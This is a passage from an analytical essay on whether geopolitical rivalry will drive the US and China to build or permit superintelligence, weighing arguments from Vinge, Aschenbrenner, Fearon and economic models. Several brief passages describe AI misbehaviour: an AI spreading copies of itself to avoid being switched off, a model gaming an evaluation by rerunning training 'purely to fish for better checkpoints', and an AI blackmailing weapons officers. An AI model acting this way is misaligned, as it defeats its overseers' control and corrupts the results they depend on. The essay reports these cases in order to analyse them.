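# Would rivalry between nations drive states to build superintelligent AI?

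## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built it. Many people who think it could kill or permanently disempower humanity also think governments will bring it about anyway, because each government fears that a rival will get it first and wants the wealth and power it could bring. Critics call this prediction naive but disagree about why, and some of its defenders call the critics naive in return.

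The argument predates the technology. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that outlawing an advance in automation only guarantees that somebody else gets it first. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) described a conversation with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, about whether the American military or another branch of government might try to prevent AI that surpasses humans, given the risks. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. Chalmers added that one might even expect an AI arms race once the potential consequences were understood.

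### Building and permitting

That short report combines two claims that need separate evidence. The permitting claim is that rivalry will stop states from halting companies that make superintelligence, and the West Point group endorsed a version of it. The building claim is that rivalry will lead states to fund and direct the making of superintelligence themselves. Chalmers's remark about an arms race is closer to the building claim. A 2013 essay from the Foundational Research Institute, a research group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering, made the building claim outright. It said that powerful militaries would not let AI research stay in private hands indefinitely, and that the US military would at some point confiscate it.

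A government has to do much less for the permitting claim to be true. A legislature that declines to pass a safety bill has permitted something, but it has not appropriated money, hired researchers or ordered anybody to build anything, and even many such decisions do not show that it will. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. The recommendation shows that the idea of building has support in Washington, but advice does not commit the government to a programme.

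Evidence that a state would build superintelligence can even be evidence that it would not permit companies to do so. If a government seized the leading laboratories' work, it would stop the companies, but superintelligence might still be built under military instead of corporate control.

Both claims are also about causes, which are hard to infer from what a government does. A government may leave AI companies alone because it fears a foreign rival, because the companies lobby well, because it wants the tax revenue, or because no minister has thought much about the subject. Only the first reason supports the permitting claim, but the inaction looks the same from outside in every case. A better test is whether a government changes its stance when its rival does.

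### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A chess program is not AGI, however well it plays, because it can do nothing else. A system that could replace workers as different as tax lawyers and chemists would qualify. Superintelligence is well beyond AGI. Chalmers suggests that it would be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

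An intelligence explosion is rapid progress that feeds on itself as AI systems design better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity would design better machines than humans can, and those would design better ones still. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much each generation improves on the last. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, capability passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations, which might not take long if the designers work at computer speed. But if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. Chalmers raises diminishing returns as a serious obstacle. The philosopher David Thorstad argues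 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported the growth assumptions they need.

Chalmers thinks that if something does block an intelligence explosion, it will most likely be a "motivational defeater", meaning that people lose the wish to build such systems or somebody actively prevents them. Governments are the obvious candidates to prevent them. Carl Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation devoted to the subject, argued by contrast that an arms race may give states reason to pursue even very dangerous research if a lead in AI may translate into overwhelming military advantage.

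At its extreme, such an advantage is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A country would have one if its AI could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher and shoot down any missiles the enemy still fired, because its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to do this and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

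Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. For example, a system might spread copies of itself across the internet because being switched off would keep it from finishing its task. It need not hate anyone to do harm. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builder of a hydroelectric dam, who has nothing against ants but floods the anthill anyway.

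A race is a contest in which arriving first is what counts, so each side speeds up because the other might get there first. Two laboratories seeking the same patent are in a race, but two countries electrifying their railways are not, even if each watches the other, because the slower one still ends up with electric trains. A security dilemma, which needs no finishing line, arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. If one state builds a missile shield to protect its cities, its neighbour's missiles become less of a deterrent, so the neighbour builds more. AI could make this worse because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess at what the other has.

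The race narrative is the public story that the United States and China are already racing to AGI or superintelligence. Even if the story is false today, it could help start a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they worry that it may feel compelled to start if the story becomes widely believed.

### Who is being naive?

Some critics say the claim wrongly treats a government as a single mind that understands superintelligence, expects it soon and reasons its way to a crash programme. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are more likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no concrete evidence or experience to go on.

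If leaders do see superintelligence as science fiction, the building claim is hard to defend, because governments do not spend large parts of their defence budgets on technology they don't believe in. But a government that does not believe in superintelligence is also unlikely to forbid companies to build it. Companies would therefore keep trying to build it even if a critic were right about what leaders think and right that rivalry has little to do with it.

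Other critics grant that leaders may come to understand the danger, but argue that this understanding would stop them. A state that loses control of a superintelligence has won nothing, so no government would knowingly build one it could not control. These critics consider it naive to think that leaders could fear a rival more than the machine.

The word "knowingly" matters because a president could order an uncontrollable machine in the sincere belief that it could be controlled. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' published views into three families. One, which they call the dominance doctrine, holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will be technically able to keep the system under control. Even a president who did not believe the system could be controlled might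 go ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

These two objections are hard to combine, because leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are not holding back out of caution. A government that came to believe superintelligence was possible could become cautious, but it could also start racing to build it, and the critics' case depends on which it would do.

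People who accept the rivalry argument answer the charge of naivety by saying it is naive to expect a rival to hold back from a technology that might settle every other contest. Vinge's remark about laws is an example. The Foundational Research Institute's essay used the word about militaries, which it said would have to be "very naive" to leave AI research in private hands. It also expressed reluctance to publicise the argument too openly, in case that sped up the race it described.

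### How near the technology is in late 2026

Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, are building advanced AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the capabilities index kept by the research group Epoch AI, with Google close behind. They also found that the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) did as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier. The strongest open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, and Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has named AGI as the company's primary objective. But China has far less computing power than the United States. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according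 to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the following month's *Epoch Brief*.

How close any of these companies is to superintelligence depends largely on how much AI can contribute to AI research. The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an outside evaluator, and Anthropic gave it a high level of access. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for METR's conclusion.

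A test from the month before had much less dramatic results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI gave two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After adjustment for how slowly its method ran, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It repeated near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote in its log that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but that progress had been exceptionally fast.

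The two results are compatible because AI can double a team's pace well before it can do the team's work alone. METR looked at a company where people and AI work together, and Epoch AI looked at whether AI alone could carry an invention from idea to working result.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nonetheless moved their forecasts to much earlier dates on 10 November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the member with the earliest forecast had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was the biggest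 reason for the change, so the forecast does not independently confirm that report. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and that the modelling may contain errors.

Their forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is what the permitting claim is about. If the dates are even roughly right, a government that wanted its own superintelligence would have little time to start from nothing, and would probably have to take over or hire existing companies.

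### What divides the parties

Much of the disagreement is about how much a lead in AI matters. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", which holds that AI that improves AI widens any gap, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. Their "replacement doctrine" expects AI to take over many human jobs without giving any country the means to overpower the rest, and a state that believes this can accept second place. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that if AI stays under control and transforms everything, it may matter much less which of today's leaders got it. He reasons that rulers put people in camps because they fear revolt, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with that much power.

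Whether leaders believe that a lead is decisive is a separate question from whether it is. A president who wrongly believes so has the same reason to race as one who rightly does. Better arguments about the technology will not show what officials in Washington and Beijing believe. That evidence has to come from budgets, orders and what officials say when they are not addressing voters or investors.

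According to Amadori and colleagues, those who expect AI to cause human extinction largely share the dominance camp's view of how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Given this uncertainty, a government can easily adopt whichever view suits it.

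The last question is whether rivals can restrain each other. The West Point consensus assumed that the United States would be stopping alone. If the United States and China could stop together, and each could check that the other had, prevention would no longer let a foreign power build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues think verification would be a key difficulty, as would getting states to accept the monitoring it needs. They also expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be far harder to police than a few giant data centres.

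## The case that rivalry will drive states to superintelligence

People who expect governments to press on towards superintelligence mostly use the same argument, though few of them spell out every step. In full, it runs:

1. Superintelligence is feasible, and may arrive soon enough to concern people now in government.
2. The first state to hold it may be able to dominate all the others.
3. No authority above states can make them all hold back.
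4. No state can be sure what its rivals intend or how far they have got.
5. Each state must therefore try to get superintelligence first, or at least must not stop companies on its own soil from trying.

The conclusion is that states will either build superintelligence themselves or permit others to build it. Fear that a ban would only hand the technology to a rival is enough to make a government permit it, but not enough to make it start its own project. To start one, its leaders would have to think that private companies will be too slow or too careless with their secrets, and that the state could control whatever it built.

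### From Vinge to Aschenbrenner

Vinge relied on competition in general. He thought each advance in automation brought too great an economic, military or "even artistic" advantage for a ban to hold. He expected safety rules to fail too, because a machine with strict built-in rules would be less capable than one without them, and competitors would prefer the more capable machine. The "someone else" who gets the technology first could be a company rather than a government, so Vinge's argument supports only the permitting claim.

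Chalmers makes the most careful case that superintelligence is feasible. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that human-level AI is therefore possible. If researchers get there by a method they can improve, such as machine learning, they should soon be able to go further. Even so, he said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Many people at the leading laboratories now expect AI well beyond human level, and much sooner. Adam Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power, as many laboratory leaders believe they will. He adds that it "is not a given" and that other researchers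 are more sceptical. The rest of the argument applies even if a government sees only a modest chance of superintelligence within one or two terms of office.

The cadets and staff at West Point argued from the feasibility of AI beyond human level to a prediction that the US government would not try to prevent it. As Chalmers reports their reasoning, such AI would carry risks for the United States, but Chinese AI of that kind would carry far greater ones. An official who ranked those dangers the other way round could accept all four premises and still favour prevention. The discussion is also weak evidence about policy, because it was an informal conversation, reported in a footnote, among people who would not make the decision.

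The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis. The term's existence is not evidence that superintelligence would confer such an advantage, or that any government will try to get one. Mateusz separates four claims that people often conflate when arguing for an American race to dominance: that AI that confers dominance is possible in principle, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States could get it soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that trying to get it is the best option even after rivals respond. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the other three for granted, but someone could accept that such AI is possible and still doubt that anyone can have it within ten years.

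The idea that states distrust each other because no authority stands above them comes from a much older debate in international relations. The political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism says that this anarchy leads states to constantly seek more power to be secure. Glenn Snyder's review of the theory, *Mearsheimer's World*, calls it "a major theoretical advance" but objects to its pessimism. Maurizio Tinnirello applies the theory to AI in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. He thinks it very likely that AI will be used for war, and cites Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. If Mearsheimer is right, a state could not count on its rivals to honour that principle.

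Offensive realism supports the claim that states will build superintelligence themselves more strongly than Vinge or the West Point discussion does, because a state that always wants more power will be reluctant to leave the greatest source of it to a private company. But the theory describes what states want, and does not predict whether or when a particular government will recognise AI as a source of power.

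Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, makes the fullest argument for building superintelligence in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He writes that states that have superintelligence will hold "complete dominance over those who don't". He expects the Chinese Communist Party to make an extraordinary effort to build it once the party understands this, and says the United States must win.

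Aschenbrenner has little hope for treaties, and compares them to nuclear arms control to explain why. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building a few hundred more would not have let either side disarm the other. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, because whoever secretly built the first few would have an enormous advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on superintelligence would be similarly unstable if a lead of a few months were decisive. He expects rivals to accept limits only after the United States has clearly won the race, when it could offer them a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs.

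His most original argument is that a large lead would give a country time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, or give a large part of its computing power to safety research. With a two-month lead, it could do neither. A government that fears losing control therefore has a reason to hurry, which is a problem for critics who expect that fear to produce restraint. But the lead only helps if the government uses it this way. A president told that China is two years behind will also hear that the estimate might be wrong and that every month of delay shrinks the lead.

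Aschenbrenner is partly giving advice, and unless leaders take it, his advice to race is not evidence that states will race. Philipp Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, points out that Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government takeover of the leading laboratories depends on rapid progress, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. Dubach also finds Aschenbrenner's forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and the claim that states will build superintelligence is a political forecast.

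### Would a lead bring dominance?

Without the second premise, the rest of the argument would apply to almost any useful technology. For example, no world government restrains states from building ships, and states hide their shipbuilding plans too.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which he puts 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. That is at least ten years of progress a year, so a lead of two or three years would match the gap that Iraq faced. At the same rate, a six-month lead would equal about five years of ordinary progress, a much smaller gap. He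 thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, but that claim depends on a very fast intelligence explosion.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers that the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, James Fearon argues that this difference is decisive. He writes that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. To dominate such a state, an attacker would have to destroy its nuclear weapons before they could be used or stop practically all of them on the way. Fearon considers the main ways AI might make this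 possible, and he intends his conclusions to apply to superintelligence as well as AGI.

The quickest method would be a cyberattack. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hackers could shut down the armed forces of a country without superintelligence. Fearon replies that states already keep their nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks, and can do so more rigorously. For messages that have to go by radio, they could combine encryption with random codes printed on paper. An attacker who got in would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, and would have to bomb them or overthrow the government before they worked again. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that AI has no reliable way to reach disconnected systems, and notes that cyberattacks have not disabled a whole society even in Ukraine, where Russia has strong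 reasons to try. That record is weak evidence about superintelligence because people carried out the attacks. Physical disconnection is a better argument because it does not depend on how clever the attacker is. But Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who operate the disconnected systems. He says only that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in such a world.

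Another possibility is to find and destroy the weapons. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that such a surprise attack has been nearly impossible because the attacker does not know where all the submarines and mobile launchers are. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors and analysis could locate even the quietest submarines now in service, and imagines millions of mouse-sized drones secretly crossing the border to sabotage the other weapons.

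Fearon's main reply is that far too many things would have to go right at once, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To have a 99% chance of complete success, it would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one, and it could not run a realistic test to find out whether it had that. The defender can make the task harder with decoys or by hiding weapons on the seabed. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be beyond even the most powerful computer possible.

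With missile defence, an attacker would not have to destroy every enemy missile, because it could intercept the few it missed. Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99%. The remaining 1%, or three missiles, could destroy three cities if they carried nuclear warheads. He expects robot factories to do much better by making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Until now, the obstacle has been cost. In an example from the same essay on nuclear deterrence, carried by the newsletter AI Frontiers, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. The essay argues that a country with a lead in AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles by automating military research. In the example, the price of interceptors would have to fall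 by more than 90% while the price of missiles stayed the same.

That might happen, but it would only protect against missiles. Fearon observes that a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes, or send them into its ports on uncrewed submarines. Both ideas are plausible. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, seemingly in part because it worries about American missile defences, and Ukraine has smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon doubts that anything short of "highly effective and near-universal mind control" could guarantee a defence against every route.

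Faster research is the hardest mechanism to assess because its results are unknown. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to find weapons that nobody can yet imagine, perhaps including a way to deactivate nuclear bombs from a distance. Fearon answers that a brilliant design still has to go through factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who want different things. Aschenbrenner's robots would replace many of those people, so this objection weakens as automation spreads, though people would still have to build the first robot factories.

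Fearon objects to the idea of unknown weapons by arguing that if AI may do anything the laws of physics allow, the only policy that makes sense is to destroy all such research everywhere. He says racing would certainly not make sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with godlike powers. This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that such weapons are impossible.

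Fearon has the stronger argument about the weapons that people have described so far. His argument is weakest on timing, because countermeasures have to be in place before the attack, and he accepts that how fast a state adopts them would depend on its politics and organisation. If AI progress is as fast as Aschenbrenner expects, a government that waits for proof that its submarines are vulnerable may wait too long. But a worried state can start hiding weapons and setting out decoys without AI, years before a rival has superintelligence.

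### Power short of dominance

A state with a lead in AI might gain a lot even if it could not disarm its nuclear rivals. Most countries have no nuclear weapons to protect them. Even among nuclear powers, Fearon thinks that AI able to remove every intruder from its owner's networks while disabling an enemy's could "greatly empower conventional operations, at least in the short run". China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. But he doesn't think a lead would let one nuclear power conquer another. He compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win even if it is weaker.

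Weisiger adds that military victory does not give the winner control. The United States had ample firepower in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. Mateusz makes the same point with the people of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age technology and have driven off everyone who tried to make contact. These examples show the limits on much stronger states that care about the harm they cause. They are less reassuring about a ruler who does not care, and Mateusz limits the claim to imposing one's values "at an acceptable moral cost".

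The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly concludes in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance" for either the United States or China. A country with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth and power by finding valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes this might be unworkable. The report considers several ways AGI could shift the balance between the two countries, including new military capabilities, influence over the world's information and faster economic growth, and finds limits to each. It also counts large-scale loss of control as a way for a country to lose power. These findings temper Aschenbrenner's argument but do not directly refute it, because his claim is about superintelligence and CNAS studied AI at roughly human level.

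In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Stefan Bauschard (2026) puts a similar question to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has argued that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. He then asks why, if AI did become powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Advocates of racing need AI that can overwhelm a nuclear power and still obeys its owners. Each condition may be possible, but evidence that AI could become that powerful tends to make it harder to believe that it would obey.

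### How long a lead would last

Even a decisive lead is of little use if a rival can steal it. Aschenbrenner himself says that security at American laboratories is so poor that China could easily take their main discoveries, some of which a researcher could explain in an hour-long call. China could also steal a finished model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with enough computers can use to run the model. If the stolen model could do AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion and might finish first by taking less care.

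Today's leads are short even without theft, since the best open-weight models trail the top closed ones by only months on cybersecurity. But running a stolen model takes chips, and China is so short of computing power that it could run far fewer copies than the owner could, so theft would shorten an American lead but not necessarily end it.

Short leads weaken the argument for racing because they leave the leader less time to turn better AI into better weapons and less time to spend on safety. They also give the other side an easier option, which is to copy the leader. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, spying on them, and then putting the technology to better use. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets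 there first. A government that believes it can do this has less reason to build superintelligence itself. But the threat of theft may push the leading government towards building it. If companies cannot keep their models safe from foreign spies, officials have a reason to take charge of the work.

### If dominance is only feared

Even if Fearon is right that no lead in AI would ever let one nuclear power dominate another, rivalry could still drive states to build superintelligence, because states act on what their leaders believe. Mueller thinks the risk of war will depend less on when AGI arrives and what it can do than on what leaders expect. Weisiger likewise expects military AI to destabilise politics only if leaders believe the stronger claims about it. The RAND and Perry World House contributors disagree about what would make those beliefs more dangerous. Sarah Kreps worries most about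 a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage instead sees speed itself as the danger, because rivals in a hurry cut corners. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its deterrent is about to fail.

Two premises do not depend on dominance. The world would still have no authority able to restrain the United States and China, and each would still have trouble seeing what the other was doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

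Leaders have to believe that superintelligence is feasible before rivalry can drive them to build it. If they do, they may not need to be convinced that it would bring dominance, only unable to rule that out. Fearon finds it unlikely that AI could give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike, but a cautious defence minister may still ask for funding because the possibility remains.

A vague fear is enough for the permitting claim, since leaving companies alone has few short-term downsides for a government. The building claim needs a fear strong enough to justify an enormous project and the risk of losing control of what it produces. Leaders could also be talked out of such a fear, as Fearon is trying to do, though not out of a real vulnerability. If nobody does, both countries could race for an advantage that neither can have. Mateusz thinks they might then end up in something like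 the Cold War, with more destructive weapons on both sides and neither able to win.

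## The economic reasons for governments to press on

A government with no foreign enemies could still want superintelligence for the wealth it might bring. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, an economy would double in about seven years instead of 35. Tax revenue would probably rise too, making it easier to fund pensions and repay public debt. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a working paper on this question in July 2026, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* A government might also fear that stopping its own companies from building superintelligence would leave its people relying on foreign ones, which could raise prices or cut them off.

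### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, works out how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. His model has no rival countries, so it isolates the economic motive. A planner who wants people to be as well off as possible decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows at rate *g*, but everybody dies with probability *δ*.

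Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, where *δ* is the yearly risk, *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year, and *g* is the growth rate. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States, because a year of life there is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. If the AI brings 10% growth and the risk is 1% a year, *δ* × *v* is 6%, so the planner should run it, but if the risk is 2%, *δ* × *v* is 12%, so the planner should never switch it on. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

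As people get richer, *v* rises because they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so at some point the planner should stop. That point depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. In both of these cases, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

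With a 1% annual risk of extinction and *γ* at 1, the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but the chance of extinction over that time would be one in three. With *γ* at 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. With *γ* at 3, the total risk worth taking is only 2%.

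Jones also considers a single gamble, in which switching on the AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently speeds up growth. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept. "Infinite wealth" means the AI makes consumption unlimited at once, and "longer lives" means it halves the death rate, which in the model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
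|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people soon get close to the ceiling. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because extra years do not lose value as extra money does, and the planner can weigh years gained directly against years lost. A planner who also cared more about future generations would accept a risk of over 90% in the infinite-wealth case, because those generations would live longer too. Without longer lives, caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious.

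Real governments may be more or less cautious than Jones's ideal planner. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would consider extinction much worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. But a president facing an election may care more about growth next year than about a disaster in ten years. The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk, so China has a stronger economic reason to gamble than the United States.

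The size of the population doesn't affect how much risk is worth accepting for growth, because everyone shares both the growth and the risk. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore accept the same risk as one that cared about all of humanity, as long as its citizens got all the benefits of growth. But it would also impose that risk on foreigners who might get nothing in return.

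The same way of valuing lives can justify enormous spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes it worth $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year per person, or about $1.7 trillion a year for the United States. No government spends close to that on AI safety, so officials either aren't doing this calculation or don't accept that the risk is as high as 1%.

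### What governments already have at stake

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were on course for more than $720 billion in capital spending in 2026, nearly three times the 2024 level, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the total for five technology giants at up to $828 billion and reported that fears about the spending had helped to cause the fall in share prices. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) projects that the whole buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That would average 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms.

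David Sacks, who was President Trump's top AI adviser until March 2026, concluded that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Bove (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* that Sacks said AI had accounted for 75% of GDP growth in the first quarter. Official figures show that investment in computers, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of the economy's 2% growth, which is about the share Sacks gave. But much of that investment has nothing to do with AI, and the figure includes imported equipment. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but GDP doesn't rise because it excludes imports.

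Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, allowed for imports and got a much smaller number. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to replay recent history without the data-centre boom. He estimated that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, because about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The rise in AI share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, the model implies that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would not be a recession. In *What If?*, Furman warns that this model tends to show small effects, partly because of its assumptions, so the slowdown could be larger.

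The stock market may matter more to politicians than GDP does. Furman found that seven companies accounted for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. A ban on superintelligence could leave open the data centres that run today's models, but it would lower investors' expectations of what AI will become, and share prices depend partly on those expectations.

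There is much less evidence that AI has made the economy more productive. Furman sees signs of it but calls them "debatable and not large". Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but that figure also rises when companies buy more equipment or use their existing equipment more intensively. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a Federal Reserve measure that strips out both effects and grew by only 0.07%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve also found small effects on productivity so far, and judged that the recent pickup probably had causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They did most of their analysis by June, so they could have missed later gains.

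Jobs are a weaker motive. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects on employment. Bove cites a pro-technology advocacy group's estimate that building data centres would create 4.7 million temporary jobs but fewer than 700,000 permanent ones. If AI began to replace many workers, concern about jobs would become a reason to slow it down.

### Competition between companies

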